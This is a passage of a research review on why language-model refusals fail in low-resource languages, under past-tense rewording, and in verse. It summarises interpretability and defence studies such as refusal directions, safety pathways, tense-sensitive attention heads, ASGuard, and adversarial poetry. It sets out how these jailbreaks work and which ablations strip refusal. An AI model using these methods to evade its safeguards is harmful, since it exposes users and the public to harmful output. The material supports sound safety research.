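A language can score low because its difference vector points in another direction or because the vector is short. The team measured this at layer 16 in versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Of the twelve combinations of model and language, only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%, with 27%, and six were slightly negative. Native speakers had corrected the translations and also written versions with local references, but these versions had nearly the same representation as the literal translations and gave similar results.

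These figures suggest that harmful requests in these languages only weakly activate the English refusal direction, at least at that layer. The study includes no well-resourced language for comparison, so it cannot show how unusual this is. Oppong and colleagues also warn that their evidence is correlational, and that the models' tokenisers split Amharic so finely that the activations may be distorted before any safety mechanism acts. Poor comprehension is not the whole explanation, though, since in one example Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

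*Minionese* covers 18 languages in three small models. It reports angles of 40 to 65 degrees (cosines of about 0.77 to 0.42) between the harm subspaces of English and other well-resourced languages. For Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese, the angles were close to 90 degrees. The subspaces are derived from the weights of linear probes. Two probes can classify equally well with quite different weights, so the angles may exaggerate the differences between languages.

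The same study looked for several refusal directions, following Wollschläger and colleagues' work on English. Only the first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts across languages. The others had near-zero or negative margins outside English. The single direction that Wang and colleagues transferred between languages may therefore be the only part of a model's refusal mechanism that many languages share.

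### Shared pathways and unstable features

Directions summarise the activity of many neurons, so two languages could have similar directions without using the same components. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for shared components in English and nine other languages. They found the neurons that contributed most to refusals and excluded those that mattered as much for ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in adjacent layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first also changed the second. They call these links safety pathways, and a small share of the pathways in each of the other languages also existed in English.

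To test whether the shared pathways matter, the team replaced the activations of the neurons in those pathways with their average values on harmless prompts. On translated AdvBench requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 31% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3 8B. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen pathways left both rates almost unchanged. Before any intervention, the models also tended to be safer in languages that shared more pathways with English.

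Oddly, disabling all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen3 raised the rate only to 83%, less than disabling the shared ones alone, although the full set includes them. The effects of disabling different pathways evidently do not simply add up. The random control also matches the number of pathways but not their importance, so it rules out less than it seems to. Still, the experiment supports the same conclusion as the ablations of Wang and colleagues by a different method: refusal in other languages depends partly on the same components as refusal in English.

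Other components may change their role between languages. An informal analysis of Gemma 2 2B used a sparse autoencoder to look for features whose activity predicted refusal. Most of the features linked to refusal in English were much more weakly linked to it in Japanese, Spanish and Dutch, and one predicted an answer in Japanese. If this is typical, a feature that predicts refusal in English is a poor guide to refusal in other languages.

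The analysis is weak evidence, however. The autoencoder had about 16,000 features, and the selection kept those that passed a 5% significance test in English. Hundreds of features could pass by chance, and these would fail to predict anything in a second language. A model judge also labelled refusals from only the first 30 tokens of each answer, and a polite Japanese refusal might not become explicit that early. Miao and colleagues switched off their pathways to see whether refusals changed, but nobody did this with the selected features.

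### Shared recognition and separate execution

The experiments so far mostly treat harm and refusal as a single signal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) measured them separately in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and the major languages of India. They compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless.

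The middle of the model carries the least information about language and represents harm in almost the same way in all six languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. A probe identified a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. Harm directions from different languages were also most alike at layer 11, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between two Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language.

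The signal was still stronger in English, where the harm direction had a length of 37.4, against 22 to 25 in the other languages. By the measure that Oppong and colleagues use, the Indian languages retained roughly 53 to 60% of the English signal, with almost all of the loss due to length rather than angle. This is far more than the African languages retained, but Sarvam was built for Indian languages, while the other models were not built for Hausa or Twi.

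To test whether the harm signal influences refusal, Kompella and Mahajan gave the model requests in Indian languages and added the harm direction at layer 10 at every step of its answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. When the harm direction was added in only a single pass, refusal words became more likely at layer 10, but the effect disappeared by the last layer. This model's refusal builds up as it writes its reasoning and answer.

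The later stages were much less alike across languages. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 128 small networks called experts and a router chooses six of them for each token. For each language and layer, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly related to whether a request was harmful. They compared the lists by the Jaccard index:

J = (experts on both lists) / (experts on either list)

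At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten experts with each Indian language. The average overlap was 0.43, equivalent to six shared experts out of the 14 distinct ones in the two sets. At layer 18, English shared at most two experts with any Indian language, and the average overlap was 0.03, no higher than chance. The overlap rose and fell in the same way across the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model that answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

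Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in every language, and that failures arise later, where each language relies on its own experts to produce a refusal. They suggest the falling overlap between languages in the experts used as a possible mechanism. To test it, they would have to send Hindi requests through the experts that English uses, or show that languages with more overlap have fewer failures. A model's last layers are largely language-specific whatever the task, so overlap would fall somewhat even if it had nothing to do with refusal.

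There is better evidence that something in the last layers suppresses refusal. Attention in the final layer reduced refusal, and halving its output restored refusal in 54% of the cases where the model had failed to refuse, with little loss of fluency. Sarvam reasons mostly in English letters when the request is in an Indian language, so some of the apparent sharing during the answer may come from a switch to English. Models that answer without reasoning first may work differently.

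### Two accounts of failure in weaker languages

These studies support different explanations of why refusal fails in weaker languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, while Kompella and Mahajan attribute them to a later step, after the model has detected the harm.

| Test in a language where refusal often fails | If the model separates harm poorly | If it separates harm but does not act on it |
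|---|---|---|
| A probe for harm | Does little better than guessing | Works well |
| Adding a direction that causes refusal to all requests | Also causes refusal of many harmless requests | Causes refusal of harmful requests first |
| Setting a new threshold for the existing signal | Helps little | Helps a lot |

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tests these predictions in three open models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten well-resourced languages and 43.9% in Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. The researchers computed one direction from the ten well-resourced languages together and scored every request by how far it lay along that direction. The AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, was above 0.85 in most languages, including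 many where the model usually failed to refuse.

The AUC can be high even when the model often fails to refuse, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If harmful requests in Swahili score between 1 and 2, harmless ones score below zero, and the model refuses above 3, the AUC is a perfect 1 but the model refuses none of the requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found a milder version of this pattern. Harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages, and the push along the direction that produced the most refusals was larger.

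This also helps reconcile the study with the small shares of signal that Oppong and colleagues measured. A language that retains only 8% of the English difference can still have a high AUC if the scores within each group vary even less. Low variation within groups cannot explain a negative share, so differences in prompts and layers must account for some of the disagreement.

The researchers next built a classifier from the well-resourced languages and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They added the direction when the classifier labeled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. This raised the average harm gap (the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones) from 34 to 54.5 points in the six low-resource languages. Such a gain from so few examples suggests that the models already separated harmful from harmless requests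 in those languages.

The result favours the second account, with two reservations. The study takes its direction from the last token of the prompt, and ablating that direction stops refusals, so it may reflect refusal as well as harm. The test was also fairly easy, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and may differ in topic and style as well as in harm.

*Minionese* used a harder test, with pairs of requests that differed only in the harmful phrase. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, probes detected harm well even where the models often complied, which again fits the second account. But in Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the late layers, so poor separation of harmful and harmless requests may be part of the problem for the weakest languages.

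The failures that remained after the classifier and steering also differed by model. In Gemma 2 9B, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had judged harmless. In Qwen2.5 7B, two thirds were requests that the classifier had correctly judged harmful but the model answered despite the added direction. Amharic was the most extreme case. The classifier recognised 84% of the harmful Amharic requests, but Qwen answered more than half of all harmful Amharic requests despite the added direction. A better harm signal or a new threshold would not be enough to fix those failures.

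## What a change of tense does to refusal

Harmful requests in the past tense bypass refusal even in English, the language most models handle best, so a poor grasp of the language cannot explain the failure. The third premise attributes it to models representing past and present differently. That difference can explain the failure only if the past tense weakens the harm signal or the refusal signal, or breaks the link between them. Park and colleagues looked for the components responsible.

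### Heads that appear only when refusal fails

They gave four open models the 100 requests from the 2024 study in both the past and present tense, and collected two kinds of pair from the answers. In "switching" pairs, the model refused the present-tense version but answered the past-tense one. In "refused" pairs, it refused both. The refused pairs serve as a control, because a component that only detects the past tense should matter in both kinds.

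For each pair, the researchers ran the model on the past-tense version and on the present-tense version, with a reply attached to each. They then scored every connection between two components, u and v:

score(u → v) = (z − z′) · (1/m) Σₖ gₖ

Here z is the output of u in the past-tense run and z′ its output in the present-tense run. The gradient gₖ measures how much the model's prediction would change if the input to v changed slightly, and the formula averages it over m = 100 steps between the two runs. If a head's output differs by 2 and the average gradient is 0.3, the connection scores 0.6. It scores zero if the head gives the same output in both tenses, or if the difference has no effect on the prediction. The score approximates the effect of copying each activation from one run into the other, which would take far too long for every connection.

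The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, pruned them further, and compared the resulting circuits. The MLPs appeared in the circuits for both kinds of pair, but a few attention heads appeared only in the circuits for the switching pairs. The researchers then set the output of these heads to zero.

| Model | Heads found | Past-tense success rate | After silencing the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
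| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 51% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 38% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10 | 28% | 22% |

Silencing the heads lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 points, while silencing the same number of random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2, so the heads have some influence on whether the attack works. But most of the attacks still succeeded, even in Llama, so most of the effect must come through something other than these heads. Gemma's drop of 4 points is about four requests out of 100, which is close to the result for random heads. Park and colleagues also tested the heads on the same 100 requests they had used to find them, which may make the heads' influence look larger than it is.

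The comparison between the two kinds of pair also has a weakness. In a switching pair, the past-tense run ends in a harmful answer and the present-tense run in a refusal, whereas both runs in a refused pair end in refusals. Some of the heads could be responding to the harmful answer and not to the tense of the question. Results for two other attacks make this less likely. Park and colleagues applied the same method to Llama and found four heads for strings of gibberish and two for requests in formal logic. Only one of these was among the eleven for the past tense.

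The heads also differ from the "temporal heads" that earlier research linked to recalling dated facts, such as who held an office in a given year. Silencing the temporal heads had almost no effect on the attack.

### What the heads detect

Park and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of each of the eleven heads in Llama to test whether the heads carry information about tense. The probes on the two heads they single out distinguished past-tense from present-tense prompts with 73.4% and 76.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probes on some other heads did worse than guessing.

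These scores are modest for a property that anyone can see in the wording. They equal 47 and 49 correct answers out of 64, which suggests the test set had only 64 prompts. If so, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Intervening only on the heads that responded most to tense was also less effective than intervening on all eleven. Some of the heads carry information about tense, and the eleven together help the attack, but the experiment doesn't establish that they help by detecting tense.

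Park and colleagues go further, proposing that the heads detect the past tense and signal that the question is about history, which overrides refusal even though the model has represented the request as harmful. They did not measure the harm signal or the refusal signal on past-tense prompts, and rely instead on Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that models represent harm and refusal separately. That finding makes their account possible but doesn't show that past-tense prompts work this way.

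Models might not recognise harm in a request that has been reworded into the past tense. Chua and colleagues found that prompts reworded by a second model had a harm signal below zero in Llama, and past-tense versions are also reworded by a second model. None of the attacks they measured relied on the past tense, so the finding isn't evidence about tense itself, but it is a reason not to assume that a model still recognises harm after a rewording.

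A direct test would measure both signals on harmful and harmless requests, each written in the present and past tense. The harmless pairs would isolate the effect of tense. Suppose "How did people boil eggs?" scores 2 lower along the refusal direction than "How do people boil eggs?", and harmful requests also drop by 2 when put in the past tense. Tense would then contribute a fixed shift, as in the simple sum of content, tense and language. If only the harmful requests dropped, the model would instead be classifying the same content differently because it is set in the past. Adding the lost signal back would show whether losing it caused the failure to refuse.

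### Training on past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the premise by training a model to refuse past-tense requests. They split the 100 requests in half, wrote 394 past-tense versions of the first 50, and paired every version with the same short refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs, mixed with ordinary conversations in four proportions. They then made 20 past-tense attempts at each of the other 50 requests, and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

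| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mixture contained 394 refusals, so only the amount of ordinary conversation changed, from about 19,300 examples in the first to about 900 in the last. The 2% mixture gave the best compromise. For comparison, Llama-3 8B had a similar past-tense success rate (27%) but refused 19% of the harmless requests.

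The test requests were new to the model, so refusal had generalized from some past-tense requests to others on different subjects. Before the fine-tuning, the model did not reliably refuse the past-tense version of a request it refused in the present tense. In this model, then, refusal generalized more easily across subjects than from present to past tense.

The over-refusal figures fit poorly with the fourth premise, that refusal training affects only the representations developers apply it to. Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not mention putting the harmless requests in the past tense. If the requests kept their original, direct form, then training on past-tense refusals also changed how the model responded to present-tense requests. The simplest explanation is that the training made the model more likely to refuse in general.

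Neither this experiment nor Park and colleagues' repair included a test of how the fine-tuned models respond to harmless questions about the past, such as how people used to boil eggs. Such a test would help because a model that had learned to recognise harm in the past tense would still answer these questions, while one that had learned to refuse past-tense questions in general would not.

### ASGuard and its cost

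Park and colleagues used the heads they had found as the basis for a defence, ASGuard. They first freeze the model's weights and train a scaling vector s for each head:

H′ = H ⊙ s

H is the head's output, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If H is (2, 4) and s is (0.5, 1), the result is (1, 4), so the scaling halves one channel and leaves the other unchanged. Training adjusts s until the model refuses past-tense versions of harmful requests. The researchers then keep the scaling while they fine-tune the weights on refusals, and remove it afterwards. They aim to teach the model a way of refusing that does not depend on the vulnerable heads.

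On Llama, they compared ASGuard with plain fine-tuning and with the same procedure applied to ten random heads outside the circuits. They measured over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Past-tense success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 28.9% |
| Silencing the eleven heads | 29% | 34.7% |
| Scaling ten random heads | 25% | 43.3% |
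| Fine-tuning with 5% refusals | 21% | 50.8% |
| Scaling the eleven heads | 13% | 66.2% |
| ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% |
| ASGuard on ten random heads | 5% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuning with 30% refusals | 3% | 80.3% |

Almost every step down the table lowers the success rate but increases over-refusal. ASGuard makes a better trade-off than most. It leads to far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than the same procedure on random heads, with a success rate only 3 points higher. But scaling random heads alone lowered the success rate by 17 points, compared with 29 points for scaling the eleven heads. Training can evidently push a model towards refusal through almost any set of heads, so the repair's success is weaker evidence about tense than the silencing experiment.

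ASGuard also made the other models refuse more harmless prompts. In Qwen, it cut the attack's success rate from 51% to 8% but raised over-refusal from 12.9% to 70.5%. In OLMo, the success rate fell from 28% to 9% and over-refusal rose from 43.5% to 69.2%. In Gemma, the success rate fell from 38% to 19% and over-refusal, already at 70.5%, rose to 88.0%. MMLU scores hardly changed in any of them.

Park and colleagues nevertheless say that ASGuard keeps over-refusal to a minimum. They base this partly on a composite score that averages the gain in refusals of toxic prompts, the avoidance of extra over-refusal, and the stability of the MMLU score. An unchanged model would score 66.7. Qwen with ASGuard scores 74.6, because the large rise in over-refusal counts for less than the rise in refusals of toxic prompts, from 79.5% to 98.0%.

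The repair also weakened attacks it had not targeted. With ASGuard trained on past-tense requests, Llama answered 1% of requests with gibberish strings attached, down from 15%, and 15% of requests in formal logic, down from 30%. Park and colleagues take this as a sign of robust generalisation, but given the over-refusal figures, it could equally mean that the model had become more likely to refuse requests in any form.

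When Park and colleagues rebuilt the circuits after the repair, ten of Llama's eleven heads no longer appeared. Probes on some of the missing heads could still distinguish the tenses, and the accuracy of one rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, a difference of one correct answer in 64 prompts. The repaired model still represented the two tenses differently while refusing in both. This suggests that the difference alone was not enough to cause the original failure.

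### The future tense

In the 2024 study, future-tense requests got past refusal less often than past-tense ones on every model. If past-tense requests succeeded only because refusal training had not covered that tense, future-tense requests should have succeeded about as often. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that fine-tuning data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about the past as more benign.

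The first would be consistent with their explanation, while the second would mean that the cause is the question's meaning rather than its unfamiliar grammar. They tested neither. The developers of an open model could check the first by counting tenses in their safety data.

Comparing past-tense with future-tense versions also helps separate the effect of the past tense from other effects of rewriting. A past-tense version often turns a command into a question and asks what other people did instead of what the user should do. Either change might weaken refusal in any tense. If the future-tense versions made the same changes, only the gap between the two tenses is specific to the past. That gap is 27 points on GPT-4o and 48 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, most of the rise over direct requests could then come from the changes both versions share.

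The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, presumably by mistake, so it does not show how closely the past-tense and future-tense versions matched. Twenty present-tense questions about other people, such as "How do people boil eggs?", would have been a better control than the direct request.

### A question about history

The other objection is that a model may answer a past-tense question because it really is a different request from its present-tense version. Many library books describe how people committed crimes, and a model that refused to discuss this history would be of little use to a historian.

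The reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models gives this objection some support. OpenAI shows users a summary of that reasoning, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in successful attacks the summary described the request as possibly harmful. The model often went on to answer, sometimes in more detail than it should have, because the request referred to history. In these cases the model had apparently detected the possible harm but treated the tense as a reason to answer.

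This is also the closest thing to evidence for Park and colleagues' claim that the model recognises the harm. The evidence is limited, because a summary is not the reasoning itself and Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't report how often the pattern occurred. OpenAI had also trained the o1 models to reason about its usage policies, which makes them more likely to mention harm than a model that answers without reasoning first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that the break between reasoning and answer may work like a filter, which would explain why o1's answers tended to be less specific.

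Many of the answers did contain what the original request had asked for. The GPT-4 judge compared each answer with the original request, not with the past-tense question. An answer counted as a success only if it scored 10 out of 10, which meant that it fully violated the guidelines and dealt with the request comprehensively. The Llama-3 70B judge was instructed to call an answer unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details. Under either standard a vague account of the past should not count as a success, yet the attack succeeded on most of the requests to GPT-4o with both judges. The lower rate with the second judge suggests that some answers were closer to history than to instructions, but most were not.

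OpenAI found the same mixture in its 2025 tests. When asked how people had promoted a prejudice, the Claude models gave a textbook-like answer. But when a tester asked o4-mini how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors in the past, it described specific methods at length, most of which would work as well today. The other reasoning models in the test, including the Claude models, resisted the same question.

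How much a change of tense alters a request therefore depends on the subject. Laws and institutions change, so an account of how they worked 80 years ago may have little practical use now. A procedure usually keeps working, and anyone who learns how people boiled eggs in 1950 can boil one today. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's observation that the attack usually worked when a request called for generic knowledge, such as a recipe, and sometimes worked less well for very specific requests, such as a poem praising a particular event.

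The harmful answers show that the models should have refused, but not why they didn't. A model could correctly represent a past-tense request as a question about how people used to do something harmful, and still be too lenient with such questions. It would then need a better rule for questions about the past, one that depends on whether the answer would still help someone planning harm.

### Past requests in a language without tense

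Requests in a language without tense can show whether the weakness lies in English verb forms. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) provides some evidence from Hausa, a major West African language. *Temporal interpretation and cross-linguistic variation*, a linguistics thesis, argues that Hausa is tenseless. Its speakers can still say when something happened, for example by adding "five years ago".

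Said and Sani wrote 60 harmful requests about matters such as fraud, exam cheating and election interference in Nigeria. Native speakers drafted the Hausa versions. The researchers phrased each request in the present, the past and the future, and in a fourth version that referred to both past and future, then gave every version to three models. The table shows the share of answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged safe.

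| Model | Language | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | English | 61.7% | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Hausa | 30.0% | 15.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | English | 26.7% | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hausa | 33.3% | 16.7% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | English | 40.0% | 15.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hausa | 48.3% | 21.7% | 76.7% |

Setting a request in the past made answers less safe in both languages and in all three models. For Gemini and Claude, the drop in safe answers was about the same size in Hausa as in English. GPT-5.1's drop was smaller in Hausa (15 points against 45), but it had already given unsafe answers to 70% of the present-tense Hausa requests, so its share of safe answers had less room to fall.

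The future-tense versions got safer answers than the present-tense ones in every row. Unfamiliarity cannot easily explain this, because refusal training would have to cover the future tense better than the present. The result fits the idea that models treat questions about the past as more benign. But a safe answer is not always a refusal. A question about how people will do something in ten years invites speculation, which may contain nothing harmful.

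The figures are rough, partly because each rests on only 60 requests. Two human experts checked 270 of the answers and agreed with the judge on 86.7%. Most of the disagreements were over harmful answers that the judge had rated safe. Even the present-tense requests got a safe answer only 40% of the time overall, far less often than in most other studies, perhaps because many were on topics where models are lenient anyway.

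How Said and Sani set requests in the past matters more than any of this. Their published English example opens with "5 years ago" but keeps its verb in the present tense. If the other requests follow the same pattern, the study tested phrases about time rather than verb forms, even in English. The fall in safety in both languages would then suggest that a reference to the past is enough to lower safety, even without a past-tense verb. The third premise would have to be that models represent past time differently, and treat it more leniently, whether a verb ending or a phrase conveys it.

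Andriushchenko and Flammarion's versions do not separate the effect of the verb's tense from that of a time phrase, because some of them combined a past-tense verb with a phrase such as "in the 2020s". A test in French could isolate the verb, since a French question can refer to the past through its verb alone. Chinese verbs have no tense, so a test in Chinese could isolate the time phrase.

Tests in Chinese could also show whether the heads in Qwen respond to verb forms or to past time. The past-tense heads that Zhang and colleagues found in a smaller Qwen model were often active only in English. If the seven heads that Park and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 7B also depend on verb forms, silencing them should protect the model against past-tense requests in English but not against Chinese requests about the past. If they respond to past time, silencing them should help in both languages.

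## What verse and other styles do to refusal

The objection that a past-tense question is really about history does not apply to verse, because a user can still ask in verse how to do something now. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 hand-written poems drew harmful answers from 25 models 62% of the time. It also found that converting 1,200 harmful prompts into verse raised the rate from 8.1% to 43.1%. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 40 short tales, which succeeded 71.3% of the time on 26 models, though each tale also came with a request to analyse its plot.

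The effect of verse varied greatly between developers. Converting prompts to verse raised the rate of harmful answers from 9.9% to 72.0% in DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% in Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% in OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% in Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer harmful answers to verse prompts than to prose ones. All these models can presumably tell verse from prose, so representing verse distinctly is not enough to make refusal fail. The smallest GPT-5 model gave no harmful answers to the hand-written poems, but the researchers suggest that small models may not understand what a poem is asking for.

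Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, quotes an explanation from the lab behind these studies. The lab compares the model's representations to a map with alarms in certain regions, and verse to a route that avoids them. This explanation applies the third premise to style and implies the fourth. Neither study tested it by examining a model's internals.

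### Taking the poems apart

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), from the same lab, tested one open model, Qwen3-14B. They gave it 1,197 harmful prompts in prose and 1,200 in verse, which another model had written from the same set of requests. Three judge models labelled the answers, and people checked the labels. The share of harmful answers rose from 10.4% for prose prompts to 46.9% for verse prompts.

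That rise reflects more than the change in style. The conversion instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, were to disguise the request as well as turn it into a poem. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average.

The team tested which parts of a poem matter by taking 30 pairs of prompts and sorting poetic devices into groups such as sound, vocabulary, syntax, rhyme, metre and imagery. They removed devices from poems that had drawn harmful answers and added them to prose that the model had refused. Changing a single device flipped the outcome in about 16% of cases, in both directions. For example, removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 harmful answers into refusals, and adding it turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers.

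With samples this small, 5 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 34%. Some borderline answers would probably flip after any edit, so measuring how much of the 16% is due to the poetic devices would require a comparison with edits of the same size that leave those devices unchanged.

Rhyme was not the cause even in the seven cases where adding it worked. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced explicit harmful terms with synonyms, so they tested vocabulary separately by putting the explicit terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose. This changed the outcomes, whereas swapping in fairly neutral terms did not. Unfortunately, they give no rates for this test, the most informative of the set.

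Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single device is necessary or sufficient, and that verse gets past refusal by both accumulating irregularities and dropping explicit words. In one example, the model kept answering after they removed several metrical devices, and refused only when almost nothing poetic was left. The verse about the boiled egg names both the egg and the boiling. If this account is right, rhyme alone would do little to prevent refusal of a harmful request that kept its key words in the same way.

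### What attention reveals about style

The same study then asked whether the model processes verse differently. For each of the first 50 tokens of an answer, the researchers recorded how much attention every head in every layer paid to each token of the prompt. They condensed these records into 72 numbers per prompt:

f(p, c, g) = mean of maxₕ a(h, l, t, i), over t in p, l in c and i in g

Here a(h, l, t, i) is the attention from head h in layer l to prompt token i while the model writes token t of its answer. The formula takes the largest value across the heads, so if one head gives a comma 2% of its attention and another gives it 10%, the comma counts as 10%. It then averages these values over the answer tokens in phase p (early, middle or late), the layers in group c (one of four) and the prompt tokens of kind g. The six kinds are figurative language, the harmful request itself, scene-setting,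 technical terms, function words such as "the", and punctuation.

The researchers trained linear probes on these numbers. They kept the prose and verse versions of each request on the same side of the data split, so that the format probe would not be tested on a request it had been trained on in the other form.

| What the probe predicts | Prompts | Accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label |
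|---|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | All | 98.5% | 50% |
| Safe or harmful answer | Prose, balanced sample | 67.3% | 50% |
| Safe or harmful answer | Verse | 65.8% | 53% |

More flexible classifiers did about as well, so the linear probes were not missing some complicated pattern in the 72 numbers.

The first row shows that the model distinguishes verse from prose, although some of the 98.5% may come from length. A head's attention always adds up to 1, so each token in a prompt three times as long receives less on average. The strongest signs of prose were high attention to punctuation and to function words, as expected if the prompts differed only in length. Still, a model that can write a sonnet on request must represent verse somehow, and a probe should be able to find it.

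Taken literally, then, the third premise is true of verse, as it is of French. It explains something only if verse changes the part of the representation that refusal depends on.

### Why the probes do not show that harm goes unrecognised

The probes in the second and third rows predicted whether the answer was harmful, not whether the request was. Every prompt in the data was harmful, so there were no harmless poems to test whether the model could tell the difference. The results therefore don't show that the model overlooks the harm in a poem, since it could recognise the harm in all 1,200 poems and still answer nearly half of them.

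The features are also taken late, when the model is already refusing or answering. A refusal is normally explicit within 50 tokens, so anyone reading the text could presumably beat 66%. The features evidently miss much of what separates refusing from answering. One reason may be that they are averaged over groups of layers, and a single group covers 33 of the 40, including the whole middle of the network, where other studies found harm signals.

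Another reason is that attention is only part of the computation. Sorokoletova and colleagues suspect that the work relevant to safety happens in the MLPs and the residual stream. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) provide some support for this in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They added harmful words to prompts for Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller and newer relative of the model in the verse study, and traced the resulting shift in its activations just before the reply. Late MLPs produced 73% of the shift, while attention reading the word directly contributed 1%. The model paid no more attention to the harmful word than to a neutral one, so a study of attention maps would have missed nearly all of this effect.

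A probe's poor performance is weak evidence that a model can't recognize harmful prompts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful prompts learned superficial patterns and did badly on new kinds of text, yet three open models classified harmful and harmless prompts very accurately when asked directly.

The verse study tested only one model, with reasoning switched off. A model that reasons first might restate the poem in plain prose before deciding whether to answer, which could lead it to refuse.

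Verse could therefore prevent the model from reading the request, from marking it as harmful or from acting on that mark. Chua and colleagues have shown that different jailbreaks weaken different signals. Researchers would have to measure the harm and refusal signals on harmful and harmless poems to tell which happens with verse. In a related test, which Sorokoletova and colleagues leave to future work, researchers would look for a direction that represents poetic style and remove it to see whether refusal returns.

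### Vocabulary, style words and the refusal signal

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring style along a direction that controls refusal. They added 24 harmful words to 96 prompts, paired each with a neutral word of the same length, and averaged the differences in activations:

μ = mean over prompts and words of [ h(prompt + harmful word) − h(prompt + neutral word) ]

Here h is the activation vector just before the reply begins. Adding this direction to the activations increased refusals and subtracting it reduced them in all eight open models tested, which had 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

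They then measured how far each of 71,583 words shifted Qwen3.5-4B along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes shifted it most towards refusal. Words that name a literary style or a tone shifted it most the other way. Compared with adding a neutral word, adding one of ten such words lowered refusal by 19 points on harmful prompts and by 30 points on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse. The researchers had also hand-picked 24 words that they expected to reassure a model, in groups such as fiction, education and professional work. None of those groups lowered refusal.

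So merely naming a style can weaken the refusal signal. But the prompts were still in ordinary prose, and the model treated the added word as an instruction to answer in that style. The effect may therefore be closer to that of an irrelevant instruction, which can also inhibit refusal, than to that of a request written as a poem. Because the direction comes from harmful words and predicts refusal, it also can't show whether the model stopped detecting the harm or detected it but became more likely to answer anyway.

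A second experiment tested vocabulary alone by replacing the word that named the harm with a milder synonym and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Refusal rates fell by 8 to 23 points across the eight models. This swap was possible in only 64% of the prompts, and for about a quarter there was no harmless-sounding word with the same meaning. Harmfulness scores from a classifier rose by at most 4 points, so most of the lost refusals evidently did not turn into harmful answers.

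Verse raised the rate of harmful answers in Qwen3-14B by 36 points. The verse and synonym studies used different models, prompts and judges, but the gap between their results is large enough to suggest that swapping one word for a synonym doesn't explain why verse works. A poem can replace many words at once and use metaphors instead of synonyms.

There is also evidence that vocabulary does not play a large role. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing trigger words from harmful prompts left refusal at 100% and a probe's harm score unchanged at 0.98. The harm score matters because a refusal rate at its maximum could hide a weaker refusal signal. Perhaps the rest of a plain sentence is enough to identify the harm without the trigger words, but a poem usually changes the rest of the sentence too.

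### Archaic, formal and colloquial wording

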